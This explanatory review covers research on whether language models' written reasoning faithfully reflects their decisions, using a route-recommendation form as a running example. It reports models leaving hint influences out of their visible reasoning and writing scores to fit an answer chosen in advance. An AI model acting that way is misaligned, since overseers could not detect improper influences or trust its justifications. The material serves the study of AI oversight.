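Much of the dispute over whether to trust written reasoning concerns tests that don't edit the reasoning. In these tests, a tester adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor, the tester labels its reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, published in December 2025, argues that this label is often wrong, because reasoning can leave out an influence and still help produce the answer.

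The paper first reproduced the usual result. For three small models on three sets of questions, the hint test failed at least 80% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The paper then applied other tests to these failures. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed over 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the researchers could apply unlearning, it showed that at least one reasoning step mattered in half or more of the cases for Llama 3.2 3B.

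A further experiment separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint but that never mentioned it, and added that reasoning to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely for all three models on all three sets, so part of the hint's influence came through the reasoning.

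The same thing happens when the depot manager's preference for Route B raises the route's safety score from 3 to 4. A hint test would correctly fail the form because the form doesn't mention the manager, and editing the score would correctly show that the answer depends on it.

The paper's other main argument is weaker. With 16 attempts at each question, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%. The paper takes this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. But adding attempts can never lower this chance. A model that mentioned the hint just 13% of the time would reach 89% after 16 independent attempts, and an officer normally sees only one form. The other two models stayed below 50%, and more attempts barely raised the chance for any of the three when the hint was a visual mark or hidden data.

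The AI judge that looked for mentions of the hint was also poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Its errors don't undermine the main finding, because the results of the dots and unlearning tests held when the researchers kept only cases with no hint words.

*Lie to Me* (2026) represents the opposing view, that models' written reasoning is systematically unfaithful. It found that reasoning models acknowledged hints in their native reasoning but left them out of the visible answer. This is a serious problem for oversight, because an officer who never learns of the manager's preference can't object to it. The two sides partly disagree about what faithful reasoning has to include. Whether a field affects the output is a narrower question, and editing the field tests this more directly than searching for missing hints.

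Even one kind of test can give very different figures. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied several automatic classifiers to 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, to decide whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. One classifier used word patterns backed by a panel of AI judges, and another was Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

| Type of hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
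|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Information from a grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All five types | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Word patterns alone gave 74.4% overall. Young attributes the gap to different standards, since the patterns match any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The choice of method also affected the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 models by one and seventh by the other. *Lie to Me* gives the same two overall rates but describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

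Tests that do intervene on the reasoning don't agree closely either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared its measure with existing ones on one model and one set of logic questions, and found correlations of about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and 0.25 with unlearning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found that one of its measures, which blocks the model's attention to parts of the text, was biased and unreliable by itself.

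Some disagreement between the tests is inevitable because they place competing demands on a good form. The recommendation should change when a planted mistake matters and stay the same after a paraphrase. When Sun and colleagues trained small models to respond more to planted mistakes, the models' scores on the paraphrase test got worse in 8 of 12 cases. Combining both scores into one number could hide that trade-off.

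### Setting a threshold

The pass mark depends on what the field is for. If officers need to correct the recommendation through the scores, the organisation might require the model to follow at least 90% of the edits that should change the winner. To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% interval should be above 90%. If the model follows 190 of 200 edits, the interval is about 91 to 97% and the field passes. If it follows 186, the interval is about 89 to 96%, so the organisation either fails the field or tests more forms. The rate at which control edits change the winner also needs a limit, such as 2 percentage points above the noise floor.

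A developer who wants to delete a field needs evidence that its effect is smaller than an agreed limit. If the limit is 2 points, the upper end of the interval must be below 2. The justification field in the example fails this test even with 2,000 forms, because its interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4. The organisation should set these limits before it sees the results, and base them on the consequences of sending a convoy down the wrong road.

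High accuracy can't replace these tests. After controlling for model and task, Han and colleagues found no statistically significant link between accuracy and faithfulness.

The pass mark should also apply to each field separately. Suppose the organisation edits scores on many forms and gets these results:

| Score edited | Edits that should change the winner | Edits the model followed |
|---|---|---|
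| Safety | 300 | 294 (98%) |
| Time | 100 | 96 (96%) |
| Road condition | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| All scores | 450 | 400 (89%) |

This form would pass a pooled threshold of 85%, even though the model nearly always ignores corrections to the road condition. The pooled figure mostly reflects safety, which has the largest weight, so one-point changes to the safety score alter the winner more often and supply more of the test cases.

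Pooling can hide differences between tasks in the same way. Averaged over the four tasks that Somov and colleagues used, Qwen 3 32B matched its fields both before and after the edit in 49% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 50%. On code traces alone, the figures were 24% and 43%.

An overall average can also hide differences in difficulty. If 200 of the 2,000 route forms were close calls, emptying the justification could raise the share of changed answers by 30 points on those and have no effect on the rest. The overall rise would be only 3 points.

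A pooled trend can disappear within the groups that make it up. Resck and colleagues tested four small open models in eight languages and found that the models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Within any one language, though, the models relied on their reasoning no more for less confident answers than for more confident ones. An organisation that saw only the overall trend might wrongly expect corrections to work best on the forms with the least confident recommendations, and send those forms to officers.

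The average size of an effect can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish a small effect on every form from a large effect on a few. On questions that mainly required knowledge, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite affected the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models depended on their reasoning for more answers in Yoruba, but the dependence was no stronger for each of those answers. The tester should therefore report how many forms each edit affected as well as the average effect.

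## When must the reasoning carry weight, and which formats make it do so?

Competent readers can check a proof line by line, even if the mathematician guessed the theorem years before proving it. The relief organisation could likewise ask whether the justification for Route B is sound and ignore how the model arrived at B. But people also correct forms and take reassurance from them. If the reasoning field played no part in the model's choice, correcting it won't change that choice, and the reassurance may be unearned.

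### The case for tolerating idle reasoning

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, come close to the mathematician's view: they want decision-makers to evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, not as a record of how the model decided. In high-stakes work, they would have models supply only arguments. For example, a doctor would receive the evidence for and against each diagnosis and then decide. But they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

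The two positions are compatible only if the reader can check everything that matters. An officer can confirm from the notes that gunmen attacked a convoy on Route A, and can recompute the total of 3.2 by hand. But the officer relies partly on the model's judgement for whether Route B deserves a 3 or a 4 for safety.

Explanations can also help people predict a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted how each one would answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. They predicted once without the explanation of the original answer and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

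```
gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Explanations from the 18 models gave gains of 11 to 37%.

Most of this benefit doesn't require the explanation to have produced the answer. The researchers randomized the order of answer and explanation, so some explanations came after the answer. They also swapped in explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The swapped explanations gave average gains of 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for the models' own. The difference is small but consistent, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about that model that another model's explanation lacks.

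The gains are also averages, and between 5 and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so someone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

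### What a fluent justification does to its readers

In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers chose the system's answers first, right or wrong, and then had ChatGPT write explanations for them, so the explanations could not have influenced the answers. The table shows how often people agreed with the system.

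| What people saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high in every condition because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on any.

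One result supports the mathematician's view. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Readers can therefore use an explanation to find a mistake in an answer even if the explanation played no part in producing it, though most readers here still agreed with the wrong answer.

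Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder questions, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who could follow the subject but were unlikely to solve the problems. Each of five groups had 25 people, who judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
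|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. Their results are more favourable to the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so the four-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers under one-sided explanations could easily be chance. Arguments for and against look promising for the same form, but they need a larger trial.

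The ratings are more troubling. After each problem, people said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full reasoning. But the one-sided explanations played no part in how R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them afterward.

### Which uses need load-bearing fields

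The dispute mostly goes away once we specify what the reasoning will be used for. In the route form, the same justification can be good enough for one reader and useless to another.

| Use of the form | What the fields must be |
|---|---|
| An officer corrects a score and expects the recommendation to follow | Load-bearing |
| An auditor approves the scores as the grounds for sending the convoy | Load-bearing, with no important ground left out |
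| An investigator looks for improper influences, such as the depot manager's preference | Faithful, which load-bearing scores alone don't ensure |
| An officer who has the notes decides independently whether B is right | Checkable |
| Another program takes the road-condition scores to update a map | Accurate |

Only the uses in the first two rows require reasoning fields that affect the recommendation. An officer who decides independently can safely use a justification that had no effect on it, provided that the facts are in the notes and the officer has time to check them. In a hurry, the same officer is more like the participants who never clicked on a source. For the first two uses, a developer can change the format so that the recommendation has to depend on the scores.

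### Splitting the question

One way to make the answer depend less directly on the request is to hide the full request from the steps that do the reasoning. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break a question into sub-questions. Fresh copies of the model answered each sub-question without seeing the original question. The model could then revise the sub-questions after seeing the answers, and it gave a final answer when it had enough information. They compared this method with ordinary chain of thought, and with sub-questions that the model wrote and answered in a single context.

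| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a biasing cue, in points | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

With separate contexts, the copies of the model that answered the sub-questions usually didn't see the biasing cue, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and the damage from the cue fell by two-thirds. But separate contexts also lowered accuracy by about four points. That was most of what reasoning had gained over the 79.7% the model scored from worked examples with no reasoning.

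In the route form, one call to the model would score Route A's safety from the notes on Route A. Its prompt would leave out Route B, the weights and the depot manager's remark. Six scores would need six calls. The scores may also become harder to compare, because nothing ensures that a 4 means the same thing in the call for Route A as in the call for Route B.

The final step in the 2023 method still gave the model the original question along with the sub-answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that the model could ignore any sub-answers that didn't fit its final answer. The method discouraged the model from answering the question directly but didn't prevent it.

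The idea has since become common in automated grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs, citing research on the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate score.

### Hiding the notes from the final step

A stricter design gives the final step only the completed fields. For the route form, the second call would receive six scores and three weights and return A or B. It couldn't base the choice on the convoy attack unless some field recorded the attack.

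*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions of this on multiple-choice questions. One deletes the question before the model answers. The other leaves the question in place but blocks attention to it. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when computing a new one. Like the mask in constrained decoding, the block gives the question's tokens zero weight while the model writes its answer. The answer options stay visible. *CASE* combines this block with special training, and the table shows their effects separately for Llama 3.1 8B on easy school science questions.

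| Version | Correct | Answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answer changed with reasoning for another answer | Answer changed with a new question but the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
| Block only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| Training and block | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |
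| Training, question deleted | 93.8% | 37.4% | 99.4% | 20.2% |

The block accounted for nearly all of the effect. Some of that effect is automatic, because with the question hidden and the reasoning removed, the model has little left except the options, and guessing among four would change the answer about 75% of the time. The result confirms that the design closes the direct path from question to answer, but it doesn't mean that the model reasons any better.

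Until someone explains the figure in the last row, this comparison is only weak evidence that deleting the question is worse than blocking it. In that row, a new question changed the answer in a fifth of cases, but it should hardly ever do so if the final step sees only the reasoning. Changed answer options may be responsible.

Deleting the notes also has an advantage over blocking attention to them when people correct the form. When a model writes a 2 for Route A's safety, it can attend to the notes, so its activations at that digit may carry information about the convoy attack as well as the number. Blocking attention to the notes leaves those activations in place, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A separate call that receives only the text has only the digit to use. If the model has native reasoning, the developer must withhold that reasoning from the second call too.

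The block adds little running time. CASE took 4.55 seconds per question, compared with 3.14 for the original model. But the block requires control of the model's internals, which rules out most hosted services, and a second call doesn't.

Both versions lose any information the fields leave out. On true-or-false questions, hiding the whole question also hid the statement to be judged, so Wang and colleagues hid only 80% of the question. Accuracy was 76.6% with 80% hidden and 71.4% with everything hidden. In the route form, a landslide warning that fits none of the three criteria would never reach the final step.

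### Computing the recommendation in code

When a fixed rule turns the fields into an answer, the final step doesn't need a model. A few lines of code can multiply the six scores by their weights and return the route with the higher total, which guarantees that the answer depends on the scores.

The drawback is that code applies the rule even when the rule is silly. Suppose a flood makes Route A impassable, so it scores 1 for road condition, but it scores 5 each for time and safety. Its total of 1.5 + 2.5 + 0.2 = 4.2 easily beats Route B's. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, explains that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently, while real rubrics contain prerequisites. The organisation can add a rule that excludes any route scoring 1 on road condition, but somebody has to think of it in advance. Mistaken scores also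 become mistaken recommendations, the same problem as with Somov and colleagues' tool.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, extend the idea to problems where the calculation differs each time. Their models write the reasoning itself as a small program, a graph in which each node is either a number or an operation on earlier nodes. Software runs the graph and takes the last node as the answer. The part that weights Route B's safety score would look like this, and it yields 2.0:

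```
[
  {"id": "n1", "type": "const", "value": 4},
  {"id": "n2", "type": "const", "value": 0.5},
  {"id": "n3", "type": "op", "op": "*", "inputs": ["n1", "n2"]}
]
```

They trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, first on example graphs and then by reinforcement learning, with points for a valid graph, a correct result and overlap with a reference graph. These are the average accuracies on three sets of maths problems:

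| Problems | Executable graph | Free-form reasoning, reinforcement learning | Free-form reasoning, trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems with redefined operators | 35% | 8% | 24% |
| Computer-generated problems | 59% | 32% | 49% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 19% | 61% | 40% |

The graphs did well on the first two sets and were usually much shorter than free-form reasoning after reinforcement learning. On competition problems they did far worse. Senatorov and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models had memorised solutions to MATH in ordinary prose, which would raise the free-form methods' scores. They also accept that graphs suit calculation and formal proof better than open-ended judgement. A graph can be used to add up the route scores, but not to decide that an attack two weeks ago merits a 2.

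In a separate experiment, the models were trained to state their own answer after the graph and earned extra points when it matched the graph's result. The researchers then edited the graph and asked for the answer again. Even after this training, the stated answer matched the graph both before and after the edit in only 40% of cases on MATH and 48% on the computer-generated problems, so running the graph gives a firmer guarantee than asking the model to follow it.

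On the school problems the figure was zero. Senatorov and colleagues had given the arithmetic signs new meanings, so that a plus might mean "add, then subtract 2", and explained them in the prompt. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct new result 44% of the time, but its stated answer matched the original, ordinary-arithmetic solution 42% of the time. They conclude that the model had memorised the originals. But a model that read its own correct graph and did the sums in the ordinary way would also give the ordinary-arithmetic answers, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it ignored the graph.

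### Tying each score to evidence

Code ensures that the recommendation follows from the scores, but not that the scores follow from the notes. Requiring evidence for each score partly addresses this.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS for marking essays and other texts. It turns a written rubric into a fixed checklist once, then uses the same checklist for every text. For each item, the model decides on 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence that software checks against the text. A formula converts the decisions into a score for each trait:

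```
share = sum of decisions / (2 × number of items)
score = lowest + share × (highest − lowest), rounded
```

Suppose safety on Route A has three items. "No attacks in the past month" gets 0 because the notes record a recent attack. Escort availability and phone coverage each get 1 because they cover only part of the route. The total is 2 out of 6, which converts to 1 + 0.33 × 4 = 2.33 on a scale of 1 to 5 and rounds to 2. An officer who disagrees with the score can then identify which item is wrong.

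RULERS then adjusts the results to match human markers, using 200 texts that people have already scored. With GPT-4o mini on student essays, RULERS reached an agreement with human scores of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Asking the model directly for a score gave 0.46, or 0.54 with the same adjustment, so the adjustment explains only part of the gain.

Without the evidence requirement, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on all four sets of texts, but each fall is small enough to be chance. The requirement is mainly useful because it lets a reader look up the passage given as evidence. The final adjustment partly undoes this openness because it uses squares and products of the trait scores, so nobody could work out by hand how correcting one item would change the result. A relief organisation that wants its officers to steer the result would do better to leave the adjustment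 out.

The system uses more text than a single request for a score, but less than separate calls for each trait. Any fault in the rubric carries over to the scores. Checking that a quotation is genuine doesn't establish that it supports the score, or that the model hasn't overlooked a worse passage nearby.

### Scores chosen to fit an answer

All the designs that force the answer through the fields share a weakness. A model already inclined towards Route A can write scores that make Route A win. The code then computes the totals correctly, but they reflect a preference that was there before the scoring.

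As with the staff that filled in its matrix after choosing, a small change is enough to reverse the result. Raising Route A's safety score from 2 to 3 gives it 3.5, and it wins. In the checklist version, the model only has to decide that the escort is "clearly present", which makes the share 3/6 and the safety score exactly 3. Of the six ways to move one score by one point in Route A's favour, four make Route A the winner and two produce a tie.

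```
notes ──► preference for A ──► scores ──► code ──► A
```

An answer-dependence check won't find this, because the code returns B when a tester changes the score back to 2. The answer does depend on the score, but the score isn't an independent assessment of the road.

How often models do this deliberately is unknown, but there is evidence that their scores aren't independent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 AI judges of student essays, meaning how far a judge's scores for separate traits moved together after allowing for the essay's real quality. On average, the AI judges' figure was about 0.12 above the pooled human figure of 0.15. The comparison depends heavily on which humans are used. One group of trained raters showed almost no halo, while another was statistically indistinguishable from the AI judges. A halo resembles working backwards from a decision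 in that an overall view sets the individual scores, but the two aren't the same.

Scoring each route in a separate context is the best available defence, because a call given only Route A has no information about whether a 2 or a 3 would win. Hiding the weights from the scoring step helps for the same reason. Neither measure stops a model from giving Route A low scores on every criterion because of the attack, so each score may need its own call, with only the relevant part of the notes.

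The organisation can also test the scores themselves. It runs the form once with a remark that the depot manager favours Route A and once with a remark that the manager favours Route B, then compares the six scores across the two runs. The roads are the same in both, so any difference beyond the noise floor is a sign that the manager's preference is affecting the scores.

### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

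Developers who can train a model may not make it rely on its scores by rewarding it when its recommendation follows an edit to them. Suppose each such change earns a point. A model that reads the notes, scores both roads and recommends the better-scoring one can earn full points, but so can a model that picks a road first, writes scores to match, and has learned to follow any edit. The reward therefore doesn't favor the first model. It may also do harm, since a model trained to follow every edit will change its recommendation even when the edit is a typing error.

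CASE's training has the same gap. It uses ordinary worked examples together with three altered kinds:

- reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model must then give
- a question with a misleading hint, such as an MIT professor's opinion, where the model must keep to the sound reasoning
- reasoning with the question removed

On the altered examples, training adjusts only how the model writes its answer. This teaches the model to use the written reasoning, which may be what a reviewer wants, but it doesn't directly affect whether that reasoning is correct.

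The figures for training without the block fit this account. Training raised the share of answers that followed substituted reasoning from 96.2% to 99.4%, and cut the share that changed when only the question changed from 35.8% to 23.0%. When dots replaced the reasoning, only 7.8% of answers changed, up from 4.2%. The model became slightly more responsive to altered reasoning but depended on its own barely more than before. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but the ordinary worked examples could account for that.

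The full method also had the highest combined faithfulness score in all six tests on question sets not used in training. This transfer is less impressive than it sounds because the block works on any question.

A model's answers can depend much more on its reasoning even as that reasoning becomes easier to corrupt. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found this by changing the prompt, without any training. When the model wrote sub-questions in a single context, its sensitivity to planted mistakes rose from 9.6 to 28.7, but the accuracy it lost to a biasing cue also rose, from 11.3 points to 16.0.

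Earlier results also support this. Sun and colleagues' models often did worse on paraphrases after training on planted mistakes. Training made the output of one of Somov and colleagues' models match its own checklist more often, but the model followed edits no better than before. Nobody has yet shown that training on a dependence test makes the fields' content more accurate. A convincing experiment would train a model on edits to one set of forms, then have experts who know the roads grade the scores on another set.

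### Asking for fewer fields

The easiest measure is to stop requiring text that nobody needs. Each extra field is another place for filler and has to be tested. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* adds that the other criteria can interfere with each new one.

Some reasoning is dispensable. Boppana and colleagues used their activation probes to stop a model's native reasoning once a probe could predict the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on recall questions and 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. Because the savings varied by task, developers should not cut the same amount everywhere. A required reasoning field can raise accuracy substantially, as it did when models sorted items by unfamiliar definitions, so a developer should compare accuracy with and without a field before removing it.

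The route form can drop the two totals, which code computes better, and the recommendation, which the code returns. The six scores stay, each with a quotation from the notes, because officers correct those entries. Where the justification should go depends on how officers use it. If they only read it, it can come after the result, where nobody will mistake it for the cause, and it could give the best case against the chosen route as well as the case for it. If they expect to edit it to change the result, that won't work anywhere in the form. The organisation would have to turn whatever they want to edit, such as the weight on safety or a rule about recent attacks, into a field that the code uses.
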